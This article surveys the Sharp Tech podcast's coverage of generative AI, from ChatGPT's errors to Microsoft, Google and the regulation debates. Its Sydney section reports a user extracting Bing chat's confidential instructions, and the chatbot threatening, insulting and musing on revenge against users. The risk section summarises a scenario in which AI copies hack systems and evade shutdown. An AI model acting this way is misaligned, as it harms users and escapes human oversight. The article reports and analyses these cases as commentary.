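# Sharp Tech's coverage of generative AI's arrival, with Andrew Sharp and Ben Thompson

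## The podcast and its first episodes on ChatGPT

Andrew Sharp and Ben Thompson host Sharp Tech, a podcast about the technology industry. Thompson also writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on technology companies' strategy, and many episodes discuss his recent articles. The show launched publicly in September 2022, about ten weeks before the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. The hosts were still settling into their format when generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) reached a mass audience.

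Thompson interned at Apple and later worked at Microsoft before Stratechery became his living. In *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022), an episode of Gilbert and Rosenthal's business podcast Acquired, he told them that journalists write about what is happening, while an analyst explains why it happened, and that he deliberately avoids breaking news. He had seen a gap between the sites that review products and the Wall Street coverage of financial results, and he set out to fill it by writing about the margins, business models and company cultures that connect products to results. He takes the same approach to AI, treating ChatGPT as a product with costs and customers at least as much as a piece of computer science.

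In *About Andrew Sharp*, Sharp lists work at SB Nation and Grantland and four years as a senior NBA writer at Sports Illustrated, during which he also attended Georgetown Law School. He then practised law in Washington for two years before returning to journalism in 2022 to host Sharp Tech. He also discloses that neither he nor Thompson owns individual stocks. In *Stratechery Plus Adds Greatest Of All Talk*, Thompson recalls that before they worked together he listened to Open Floor, the Sports Illustrated podcast Sharp hosted with Ben Golliver, and liked its conversational tone and running jokes. Sharp Tech pairs a host without a technology background with a specialist, and in November 2022 Thompson called the result an "engaging and approachable conversational format". The episode list for *Sharp Tech with Ben Thompson* includes a "Beginner's Guide to Spotify", another to ChatGPT, and an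 October 2022 segment called "Interrogating Andrew on Tech", in which the roles seem to have been reversed.

Thompson (2022) announced two episodes a week, a free one and a subscriber-only mailbag answering listeners' questions. Both came with a Stratechery subscription at $12 a month. By 2023 each podcast in the Stratechery bundle had more than 10,000 paid listeners, and thousands more followed the free feeds, which by then carried clips and occasional full episodes.

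Few full transcripts of the podcast are available. Most episodes have show notes with a description and a list of linked reading, though only the reading list survives for some of the early ones. Bill Bishop's China newsletter published a transcript of a joint episode in November 2023, Sinocism's *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*. The podcast app Metacast advertises one for the main ChatGPT episode, Sharp Tech's *A Beginner’s Guide to ChatGPT* (2022), but its public page has only a short description. The show notes record what the two men discussed and what they recommended reading, and Thompson's articles from the same weeks show what he thought. There are no equivalent articles by Sharp from 2022, and the notes to the three episodes on generative AI that autumn include none of his questions in his own words.

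### Before ChatGPT

The first of those episodes, "What AI Is Today and What It Might Be Tomorrow", went out on 13 September 2022, a week before the public launch. The reading list in its show notes is mostly about image generation. It links to the image generators DALL-E and Midjourney, two articles about such tools in The Verge, and several pieces by Thompson. The first Thompson piece listed, Stratechery's *The AI Unbundling*, supplies the argument behind the episode.

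Thompson divides the life of an idea into five steps: creation, substantiation, duplication, distribution and consumption. Substantiation means turning the idea into a text, picture or song. When people could only speak, all five happened at once, in one place. Writing separated consumption from the rest, because people could read an idea long after its author had written it down. Copying by hand was then the bottleneck, until the printing press removed it. Distribution became the next bottleneck, and whoever controlled it made the money. Thompson, whose first job was delivering newspapers, argues that papers owed their profits to printing presses and delivery boys far more than their editors liked to think. The internet made distribution free. Creation and substantiation were still tied together, since people with an idea had to write it down or draw it themselves, but Thompson expected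 AI to separate the two.

Thompson illustrated the article with images he made in Midjourney. He had asked for "a door that is slightly open with light flooding through the crack" and got a door with a stripe of light down the middle and a flood of water. The newspaper boy was missing several limbs, and the bicycle had no handlebar. Thompson used the pictures anyway because they conveyed what he meant and cost him nothing beyond the $600 a year he was already paying Midjourney.

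The framework implies that creators whose work resembles everyone else's will have to compete with machines that produce more of it for almost nothing, while distinctive creators will become more valuable, as happened to publishers on the internet. Thompson conceded that artists were right to worry. He had assumed that AI would favour giants such as Google and Facebook, which could afford to collect and clean huge datasets. He revised that view because the new models were trained on barely filtered scrapes of the internet, and one of them, Stable Diffusion, was free to download and run at home. He has kept using the framework since. Stratechery's *Content and Community* returns to it after ChatGPT, and an entry in Stratechery's *AI & Machine Learning* archive sets Thompson's analysis of Apple's earnings beside one by OpenAI's Deep Research tool to show that substantiation can be separated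 from creation.

The five steps don't include checking. This hardly mattered for pictures, since anyone can see that a boy is missing a leg, but a false sentence looks exactly like a true one. Sharp and Thompson discussed checking AI's work before ChatGPT was released. Their mailbag of 20 October 2022 included a segment called "Validating AI Work Product", three weeks after another mailbag had discussed *Terminator*-style fears of AI.

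### The beginner's guide

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the 57-minute "Beginner's Guide" followed on 5 December. According to the description, Sharp and Thompson discussed the online reaction, how OpenAI had evolved, how its chat technology works, and the difficulty of presenting answers that are "usually right but sometimes demonstrably wrong". They ended with the "Twitter Files", internal Twitter documents released the previous Friday.

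The episode's full title promises to explain why "Tech Twitter is Euphoric". One item in Sharp Tech's reading list gives the flavour, though euphoria may not be the right word for it: a tweet comparing the moment to waking up to news of the first nuclear explosion. The tweet came from a user called @styleus and not from either host. Thompson's own explanation is in Stratechery's *AI Homework*, the first link on the same list. By his account the underlying technology was two years old, and the excitement came from the packaging. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and generating an answer yourself is a different experience from reading examples of what a model can do. He had seen the same jump in interest when Midjourney made image generation easy. (Whether the excitement was justified is a separate argument, which the show returned to for years.)

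ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Thompson named GPT-3 as the model underneath ChatGPT. The episode description has "ChatGPT 3.5", which is closer, because OpenAI had built the chatbot on a later refinement of GPT-3. OpenAI then trained the model further, using people's ratings of its answers to shift it towards the kind they preferred. The chatbot appeared to remember a conversation because the software sent the earlier messages back to the model with each new one.

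That procedure never checks a sentence against the facts. Thompson said ChatGPT has no internal record of right and wrong, only a statistical model of which pieces of language go together. This is often enough. ChatGPT correctly listed the first ten prime numbers because, Thompson said, the list was already somewhere on the internet. But it failed to give 8,742 as the answer to 4,839 + 3,948 − 45. Few people, if any, had ever written out that sum, so the model had to produce something that looked like an answer. One user got ChatGPT to imitate a Linux computer, on which a program for finding primes appeared to finish in about 10 seconds, compared with 30 on the user's real machine. ChatGPT had made a good guess at the output without running the program.

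Thompson sums up the difference by calling calculators deterministic and AI probabilistic. This is helpful, but it conflates consistency with correctness. A language model set to always choose the likeliest next word would give the same reply to the same question, as a calculator does, and the reply could still be false. A calculator is reliable because it carries out the addition, whereas ChatGPT, in December 2022, was producing text that resembled additions it had been trained on.

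### Homework

*AI Homework* opens with an example from Thompson's own house. His daughter was preparing for a class exercise called "The Trial of Napoleon", in which she would play the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a witness for the defence. Thompson put her question to ChatGPT a few hours after its release. The answer was confident, gave supporting evidence and cited Hobbes's work, but it was completely wrong. It described Hobbes as a supporter of checks and balances, when he held that the only workable alternative to anarchy was a monarch with absolute power. John Locke wanted to divide power between an executive and a legislature, and Montesquieu later added a judicial branch. Thompson's guess, which fits the way the model works, was that students' essays almost always mention Hobbes and Locke together, so Locke's ideas sit close to Hobbes's name in the training text.

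Schools had coped with calculators by making pupils show their working. Thompson thought this would fail for essays, which have no single path to the right answer, and that a ban would be futile. He proposed requiring AI instead. A school would buy a system that records every answer it gives to students, so that teachers could tell if anyone had used something else. The system would often give wrong answers, sometimes by design, and the assignment would be to find them. Students would learn to verify and edit instead of repeating what others had already written many times. He borrowed the principle from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user because any of them may be hostile. He added that the skill was already worth having, since people on the internet also assert false things with great authority.

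Not every teacher agreed that homework was in danger. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a teacher who had already received assignments written by ChatGPT argued that it was, or at least ought to be, "basically useless" for college work. This is partly compatible with Thompson's view, because he had in mind book reports that ask students to repeat familiar material, and teachers can set harder assignments.

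The more serious difficulty is that readers must know enough to catch an error. Thompson spotted the one about Hobbes because he knew what Hobbes believed. His daughter was asking for help, as people usually are when they question a chatbot. If only people who know the answer can check it, the proposal fails for everyone else. But *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a middle position in which some users don't know the answer but can test a possible one by running code or looking something up.

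How much knowledge the test requires depends on the subject. Checking the sum takes ten seconds with a calculator, and a rough estimate of 8,700 is enough to rule out a wild answer, though not one that is off by ten. Checking the list of primes requires knowing what a prime is. The Hobbes answer is much harder to check. It was false but came with a citation, which would have reassured a reader who takes references as a sign of care. To refute it from the source, a student would have to follow a seventeenth-century argument well enough to see that it supports the opposite conclusion. An encyclopedia would be quicker, but she would first need some reason to doubt the answer. Asking ChatGPT to justify itself can't replace these checks. As Thompson later explained in Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*, when a user asks for its reasoning, the chatbot predicts a suitable reply from the conversation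 so far, so the same process produces both the mistake and the explanation.

Thompson's article contains evidence that checking can fail even where tests exist. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators said that thousands had arrived, that many looked good but were wrong, and that spotting the errors often took a detailed reading by someone with subject expertise. Many of the people posting them had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check. The volunteers could not keep up because refuting an answer took far longer than the seconds needed to generate one. Thompson concluded that people should treat AI output as a first draft. He cited the "sandwich" workflow of the writers Noah Smith and roon, in which a person prompts, the machine offers options, and the person chooses and edits.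 The moderators' experience suggests that this works when the person choosing and editing is competent, and that a site open to anyone cannot count on that competence.

Thompson's imagined classroom solves part of the problem, because students who know that the system plants errors have a reason to be suspicious, and looking for the errors makes them read Hobbes. Outside the classroom, nobody plants errors or marks the result, and people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. Verification also seems to need more of the old kind of learning than Thompson allowed. A reader who remembers from school that Hobbes wanted a strong king will notice a false claim about his views, which someone who has learned only how to look things up will probably miss.

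### Start-ups

Three days later, the show returned to ChatGPT from a business perspective. The description of Sharp Tech's *When AI Moves Faster than Products, Microsoft's Evil Genius* (2022), dated 8 December, lists "more questions on ChatGPT and what the future of start-ups may look like", alongside segments on Microsoft's acquisitions, Australian regulation and Thompson's Spotify listening. The public version lasts 13 minutes and is probably an excerpt from a longer subscriber episode. The notes don't include either man's conclusions about start-ups.

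The title does match an argument that Thompson had quoted that week in *AI Homework*, from an interview with Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the programming site GitHub. Friedman had left GitHub expecting a wave of new products built on AI models, and "then there kind of wasn't". He said researchers kept delivering new abilities while entrepreneurs had barely begun to ask what to do with them, which he called a capability overhang. He partly blamed young AI companies for modelling themselves on OpenAI, which was half start-up and half research lab. In his view, they were competing for publications and citations when they should have been looking for customers.

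Thompson also gave a simpler reason, which was cost. OpenAI charged outside developers 2 cents for about 750 words from its most powerful language model, or 12 cents if they had customised the model, plus the cost of customising it. A start-up giving away 100,000 answers of that length a day would owe OpenAI $2,000 daily at the lower price and $12,000 at the higher. Some companies avoided these fees. Lensa, a photo app that had just become popular for its AI portraits, used Stable Diffusion, which anyone could run without paying OpenAI. Thompson's update on Lensa is on the 8 December reading list. For text, Thompson thought advertising might eventually cover the cost. Meanwhile, OpenAI, with Microsoft's funding, had released the first free chatbot to reach a wide public, so any start-up that bought its text from OpenAI now had to compete with its supplier's free product.

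## Microsoft, Bing chat and Google's response

The first Sharp Tech episode of 2023, published on 12 January, moved on from start-ups to the largest technology companies. Over 70 minutes, Sharp and Thompson discussed reports of a big Microsoft investment in OpenAI, the bull and bear cases for Google, and what would happen to the internet once machine-written text flooded it. The first link in the show notes is to Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*, in which Thompson considered whether generative AI would help or hurt Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

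### The big five in January 2023

Thompson took his test from Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen called a technology sustaining if it improves products in ways that existing customers already value. A disruptive technology starts out worse by the usual measures but is cheaper, simpler or more convenient, and it improves while managers at the established company dismiss it. Thompson added that start-ups don't always beat established companies when technology changes. Apple and Google were established companies when they came to dominate smartphones. Microsoft struggled in smartphones but did well renting software online, partly because it was already selling subscriptions.

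By this test Apple, Amazon and Meta had little to fear. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, programmers had made it small enough to run on an iPhone. Apple had since optimized the model and its operating systems for each other, so developers could offer image generation without paying for servers. Amazon rented out the graphics chips that run AI models, although it had to guess how many to buy. Meta needed AI for its existing advertising business. Apple's privacy rules had cut off much of the data Meta used, and Thompson expected statistical models to fill the gap by estimating whom to target and which ads had led to a sale.

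Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying the new language models, and the company was rumoured to have a far better chatbot than ChatGPT. It had released neither that chatbot nor its image generator. Thompson compared Google to Kodak, which invented the digital camera but made its money from film. Kodak's managers told themselves that digital cameras would take a very long time to catch on, and they were right, as digital cameras took more than 25 years to outsell film ones. Kodak paid billions in dividends in the meantime and went bankrupt in 2012.

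Clicks were Google's equivalent of film. Advertisers bid for a place beside the search results and pay when somebody clicks, so a user who chooses a link may also be choosing the winner of an auction. An assistant that just gives the right answer removes that choice. Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which skips the results page, had always had the same problem. Thompson had asked "where do the ads go?" seven years earlier, in an article about Google's voice assistant.

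He hedged the forecast, noting that the most lucrative searches, such as those for travel and insurance, might not suit a chatbot, and that he had predicted Google's peak once before and been "hilariously wrong". He still thought he could see the outline of the peak, even if search kept producing cash for years. That makes the prediction hard to test, because a decline as slow as Kodak's could include decades of excellent results. In his bull case, OpenAI would become the platform on which other AI companies built their products, and Google would be the strongest alternative supplier.

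Microsoft seemed to Thompson "the best placed of all" because it rented out computing, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and could add AI to its office software and charge subscribers more. Its search engine, Bing, brought in some revenue but not enough to matter much, so Microsoft could risk Bing's business model for a chance to take users from Google.

### What each partner supplied

Microsoft took that chance on 7 February 2023, when it launched a new Bing with a chatbot. An OpenAI language model handled the conversation and supplied general knowledge up to 2021. Bing's ordinary search engine found recent pages, and the chatbot's answers linked to them. After the event, Thompson interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and published the conversation on Stratechery as *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam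 Altman*.

Thompson described the arrangement as nearly unprecedented in the industry. Microsoft was putting up all the money and seemed set to receive nearly all the gains, but it had to tie its future to an unproven start-up to get them. OpenAI built the models, and Microsoft supplied the computing and built the products. The Guardian put Microsoft's investment at $10 billion. Altman said the partnership began when he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talked for a few minutes at a conference in the summer of 2018, and that Scott did most of the work from then on. Few other companies could have provided as much capital and computing as OpenAI needed.

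Thompson suggested that OpenAI was happy to give away smaller gains, such as better search results, in exchange for the resources to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Altman objected to the phrase "giving away", saying that OpenAI was getting computers in return, as well as data from the people who used Microsoft's products. When asked whether Microsoft now depended on another company for its most important technology, Scott replied that spreading scarce researchers and chips across many competing projects achieved little. Microsoft had stopped some of its own AI work and sped up the rest.

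Thompson also doubted that two companies could build one product, since new products usually need technology and design to develop together within one company. Altman had once imagined training a model and simply handing it to Microsoft. In practice, OpenAI needed Microsoft's advice early in a model's development, and Microsoft needed OpenAI's help to deploy it. They had learned this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that required work from OpenAI, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. Altman admitted that the mutual dependence was "a little bit scary" and that no contract could protect either side from it.

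The two executives were vaguer about revenue. Thompson had noticed that almost every demonstration went straight to the chat window, where users no longer pick the winner of an ad auction. He asked whether chat might destroy value in search, which Microsoft, with a 4% share, could tolerate but Google could not. Altman said he would not feel great about it if he had a "lethargic search monopoly". Scott answered that Microsoft would benefit from a larger share even if each search earned less, and that its engineers had already cut the cost of running the chatbot enough for advertising to pay for it. Neither could describe the ads, but Altman found it inconceivable that they would fail to "ring the cash register" on something so valuable.

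### Two flawed demonstrations

Google tried to get in first when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard in a blog post on the Monday before Microsoft's event. The company held its own event in Paris that Wednesday. Thompson remarked that an actual product would have been nice. An advertisement for Bard showed an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Google's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day.

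"Google vs. Bing Begins" followed on 9 February. The public version lasts under ten minutes, and its description mentions reactions to both demonstrations and a reply to a listener who wanted a bear case for AI. The reading list in the show notes includes an Ars Technica report whose headline describes Google as "embarrassing itself" in Paris.

Microsoft's demonstration turned out to be no more reliable. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, called it full of errors, including wrong figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's quarterly results. Thompson devoted an update to the errors and asked why nobody had caught them. He had already seen a smaller error on launch day, when Bing summarised his view of the economy decently but, in another answer, attributed to him a whole paragraph he had never written.

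Accuracy probably had little to do with why investors reacted differently to the two companies. Google's mistake was a single sentence that any astronomer could correct, and it appeared just before an event meant to reassure people. Microsoft's mistakes were buried in financial tables and took about a week to become widely known. Google also had far more to lose. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, describes a company trying to compete in chatbots without wrecking its main source of income.

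### Sydney

As more people got access to the new Bing, they began posting replies from it that were odd as well as wrong. In one exchange the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and that the latest *Avatar* film had not come out. After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it told him that its rules were "more important than not harming you". Another user, Kevin Liu, had earlier revealed that Microsoft called it Sydney internally.

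Thompson at first treated the *Avatar* exchange as another factual error. He then spent about two hours drawing out Bing chat's personality himself, and his account, *From Bing to Sydney*, became Stratechery's most-viewed article of the year (2023).

In the early replies that Stratechery reproduces, the chatbot called von Hagen friendly and said it would report any harm to its developers, because revenge was against its rules. It then generated several paragraphs about how it might take revenge on him, but they disappeared before Thompson could save them. It refused to repeat them, and as the argument continued it asked Thompson, "Why are you a bad researcher?"

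In a new session the chatbot described an AI that was its opposite and named it Venom. The chatbot wrote that Venom might say Liu had no friends, no skills or no future, and that this would not be a nice thing to say. Other characters followed, including Fury and Riley. Riley said that Sydney felt constrained by her rules and that Riley had more freedom. In the last exchange before Thompson wrote his article, he and the chatbot argued over whether Sydney was a girl. The chatbot told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him and report him to its developers. It added, "I'm going to forget you, Ben," and said it hoped he would learn from his mistakes.

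Thompson called this the most surprising experience he had ever had with a computer. The day before, he had written that people might not care much about wrong answers, since they enjoy talking to and learning from other people who are often wrong. Now he thought the focus on facts, including his own, missed the point. He was disappointed whenever the chatbot ran a search, because the results interrupted the conversation he wanted to have. He pointed out that inventing answers, though a defect in a search engine, is also a kind of creation, and here it had made him feel something.

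This led him to reconsider Google. If the appeal of chatbots lay in conversation, they might not threaten search. He saw them as the next step after social media. Facebook shows people posts from their friends, TikTok picks videos from everyone on the service, and a chatbot produces material for each user. He expected large companies to avoid products like Sydney and another company to sell one.

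The podcast took up the argument on 16 February in an episode titled "The Bing to Sydney Epiphany, Search as an AI Red Herring". Sharp and Thompson discussed Thompson's takeaways, why the focus on search might be a mistake, and the "refreshing weirdness" of a chatbot with an attitude. They also discussed empathy and what the next frontier after nuclear technology might be. The title also mentions a move to a cabin in an undisclosed location. The notes don't include who was planning to go or how Sharp reacted to the epiphany.

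### A personality or predicted text?

Sceptics thought Thompson had been fooled. Super Punch's *The stages of playing with GPT-3* (2023), a blog post published the same day as his article, opens with a joke by Mike Solomon about users who start out thinking a language model can do anything and end up calling it "spicy autocomplete". The post compares the excitement over Bing to the excitement over AI Dungeon, an earlier text game run by a language model, which had also felt like magic for a while. On this view, the chatbot had no underlying character and sounded resentful because that was a plausible way to continue the conversation, given the many stories about resentful machines on the internet.

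Thompson had anticipated some of this. He wrote that he was anthropomorphising and did not think Sydney was sentient, although he now felt some empathy for Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired after he publicly claimed its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He also offered an explanation based on text prediction. A model trained on the whole internet learns from the words of many kinds of people, and it might settle into imitating one of them, in this case someone clever who feels constantly disrespected. Thompson took the idea from a Twitter user called janus and said he didn't know if it was true.

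Thompson's own observations support the sceptics more than he acknowledged. He could not reproduce other people's results by copying their prompts, and he had to coax the personality out over a long conversation. It often vanished after a search result. Thompson thought this happened because the software gave extra weight to its most recent answer, so a page of bland results pulled the next reply back towards ordinary Bing. This suggests that the personality was a product of the preceding text. Thompson compared the experience to *Hades*, a video game in which the player keeps starting over, which is not far from comparing it to AI Dungeon.

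His commercial argument still holds despite the objection, because people can be gripped by a character that has no feelings. His wish to know how Sydney felt is harder to defend, since the transcript gives no evidence that Sydney felt anything. The following week, an episode of Kevin Roose and Casey Newton's technology podcast Hard Fork, *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023), took a middle position, describing Bing's AI as not sentient but more than "glorified autocomplete".

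### The Viking funeral

Roose, a New York Times columnist, had come away "deeply unsettled" from his own two-hour conversation with the chatbot. Near Media's *Google Bard + 230, Crazy Sydney, Metaverse Meh* reports that other writers were calling it creepy and unhinged, while Microsoft defended it in a blog post as a work in progress. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. This ruled out the long conversations that had produced Sydney, though the model may still have been capable of the same behavior. A week later The New York Times noted that Microsoft was already loosening some of its restrictions.

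The hosts marked the occasion on 20 February with Sharp Tech's *A Viking Funeral for Sydney the Chatbot, Meta’s Verified Experiment* (2023). They offered parting thoughts, answered a few emails "as Sydney passes into the afterlife", and compared people from the Stratechery podcasts to chatbots. Sharp Tech's reading list includes a Forbes story on Microsoft's limits, with a headline about the chatbot's desire to steal nuclear secrets, and the trailer for *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. Thompson had compared Sydney to the film in his article. Sharp finally watched it in May 2024 and reviewed it on the show.

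Thompson was right that a large company would retreat from Sydney, and Microsoft did so within a few days. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the hosts were still interested in chatbot personality and discussed which prompts give a language model the right tone.

### Google's chief executive and Microsoft's assistant

By late February, attention had turned to Google's leadership. Thompson used the distinction between peacetime chief executives, who extend an advantage, and wartime ones, who fight off a threat to the company's survival, to explain why Pichai might be under scrutiny. The title of his update mentions both peacetime chief executives and Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft from 2000 to 2014. The reading list for the 27 February episode included the update, an earlier Thompson piece evaluating Pichai, and articles about former employees who said Google had lost interest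 in its users.

In that episode Sharp and Thompson compared Google to the Microsoft of the mid-2000s to illustrate "the good and bad of dominant companies". The comparison is partly favorable to Google, because although Microsoft missed the smartphone, its profits gave it time to build the cloud business that let it supply OpenAI. The show notes contain no verdict on whether Pichai should go.

The 20 March episode, "Appropriate Fear of Microsoft", came four days after Microsoft announced Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs. The hosts discussed what Copilot could mean for Google, for companies that sell business software by subscription, and for the executives who buy it. The reading list again included *AI and the Big Five*, in which Thompson had written that Microsoft needed to make its AI helpful and not a nuisance like Clippy, the animated paperclip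 that used to interrupt people writing letters. The hosts also discussed whether offices can be optimised too far, with a comparison to basketball's midrange jump shot, which many teams gave up as inefficient. The comparison sounds like one from Sharp, a former NBA writer, but it isn't attributed to either host in the episode notes.

### How the early judgement held up

The hosts returned to the subject in "Bing vs. Google Six Months Later" in August 2023, again without a recorded conclusion. Thompson gave his conclusion in mid-2025, in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. He wrote that Bing had gained little ground, if any, that Microsoft had "promptly nerfed" Sydney, and that start-ups had overtaken GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which Altman had said depended on trust, was deteriorating, to the point where OpenAI was threatening to complain to competition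 authorities. Thompson still liked Microsoft's position because of its data centres and its hold on business customers.

Google had done better than Thompson expected. He now rated its infrastructure and data the best of the five and its models good. It designed its own AI chips (TPUs), and every website needed to let in the crawler that collects pages for its search engine. It had also put AI-written summaries above its search results, and so far it was not earning less from each search. But Thompson still considered chatbots disruptive to Google, and he thought ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its lead than lose it.

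Within months there was reason to doubt that last judgement. The podcast's 21 November 2025 episode opened with Google's new model, Gemini 3, and its "terrific benchmark results". The episode description also covers why TPUs give Google a sustainable cost advantage. Because Google designs these chips itself, it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on each one. The saving matters more for chatbots than for ordinary software because every answer uses computing time. The hosts also asked what would happen to OpenAI if ChatGPT could not incorporate advertising. The episode linked to the 2023 interview in which Altman had been confident about the cash register.

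Two weeks later Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI in response to Gemini 3. The 5 December episode covered "real concerns" about ChatGPT's market position and OpenAI's missed opportunity in advertising. Its reading list includes a report that OpenAI was delaying its ads to concentrate on the chatbot. In January 2023 Thompson had asked where Google would put its ads if people stopped clicking on links. Google was still selling ads nearly three years later, when OpenAI had yet to introduce its own.

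Nylen (2025), in *Will AI disrupt Google's dominance of search?*, reports an argument by the Acquired hosts Gilbert and Rosenthal that the Bard launch was a blessing in disguise, because Google might have fared worse in court if it had looked unbeatable in AI from the start. A judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search later decided against changing much about its business, partly because he expected AI to provide competition. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, values Google at around $3 trillion but calls its future "far from certain".

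Google's recovery continued in 2026, though much of it was outside search, the business Thompson had worried about. In May Stratechery reported that Wall Street loved Google's results because its AI investments were already bringing in money, and Thompson suspected that all of this might be due to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Thompson recounted that in June Google issued shares to Berkshire Hathaway to raise capital and agreed to buy computing from SpaceX. Both deals suggest that Google had more demand than it could meet. This resembles his old bull case, in which Google prospers by supplying other AI companies.

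Microsoft's position had become less certain. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2023, but by April 2026 it had negotiated a new deal with OpenAI, and Stratechery was interviewing Altman and the head of Amazon's cloud business about a partnership between OpenAI and Amazon. When Thompson interviewed Nadella that June, they discussed what Microsoft's role in AI should be.

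## AI risk, regulation and the OpenAI board crisis

Sharp and Thompson discussed the dangers of AI before ChatGPT was released. In the Sharp Tech mailbag of 29 September 2022, they considered whether fears inspired by *The Terminator* are reasonable. The show notes don't include their answer, but the reading list has two pieces by people who took the danger seriously: a post on the policy newsletter Slow Boring and Holden Karnofsky's essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined".

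Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could be dangerous without killer robots or a machine far cleverer than any person. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could cooperate, earn money, break into other computers, recruit human helpers and set themselves up where nobody could switch them off. He thought they could take control if they all aimed to. He left the question of why they would have that aim to other essays, and sceptics tend to challenge that part of the argument most.

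### A pause or a shutdown

On 27 March 2023 Sharp and Thompson released "Evaluating AI Risk and Entering an Era of Incredible Unknowns". Three days later they discussed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the laboratories should use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. Brookings quotes the letter's underlying question of whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

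The reading list for that episode also links to an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone, and that learning to build one safely might take decades, so a six-month pause would not help much. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and states willing to destroy a data centre used to break it.

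The episode title includes "Reactions to that AI Open Letter", but the notes contain only links, the last to a parody video called "Harry Potter by Balenciaga". There is no record of what either host said about the letter or about Yudkowsky. In November, Thompson wrote that he had staked his claim "in opposition to AI doomers and the call for regulation". The notes have nothing comparable from Sharp.

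### The executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Sharp Tech episode of 2 November covered the order, "the accidental lesson of all the analogies to nuclear technology" and "competing systemic priorities that create AI questions without clear answers". Its reading list includes the trailer for a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, along with an Associated Press report that Biden had watched the film at Camp David and that an aide said it gave him more to worry about.

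Thompson gives his own view in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, the first link. He begins with Bill Gates's 2019 claim that the American antitrust case caused Microsoft's failure in smartphones. Thompson doesn't believe it. Microsoft had a pocket operating system in 2000, eight years before the first Android phone, but Gates imagined the phone as a small accessory to a Windows PC. When an interviewer asked Gates and Steve Jobs in 2007 what phones would do in five years, Gates listed functions. Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he would not have expected maps on a phone. Thompson thinks innovation works this way, with people inventing uses that nobody predicted and editing them afterwards.

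He thought the order made Gates's mistake, because its drafters could imagine a spreadsheet putting bookkeepers out of work but not the industries that spreadsheets would make possible. The order listed harms such as help with bombs, dangerous chemicals and cyberattacks, but he thought the internet already made these easy to bring about. He accepted that oversight had a role, but called it "a blunt instrument best applied after the invention".

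His other argument was about who benefits from regulation. Five months earlier, many AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft and none from Apple or Amazon. Meta, which was giving its models away, had only two, both junior employees. If regulation protects established companies, he wrote, it was notable that the early winners were the most alarmed yet had not stopped work. He relied heavily on Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, in which the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky also calls the order regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

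The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Thompson suggests that OpenAI signed because it was ahead, and that Google signed because it was slow to release products and would gain if everyone else slowed down too. A theory that explains both signatures equally well would have been hard to refute with any list of signatories. He also overstated what the order did. He wrote that companies could exceed its limits on model size if they were "registered and approved", but crossing the threshold required them to report, not to get approval. Reporting is still easier for a company with lawyers, so a milder version of the point about incumbents holds.

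A more serious objection is that some harms can't be undone. Thompson quotes the extinction statement but discusses only its signatories' motives, and a society could recover from the dangers he dismisses. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If those researchers are even roughly right, waiting for harm before regulating is a bad policy, however well it worked for phones.

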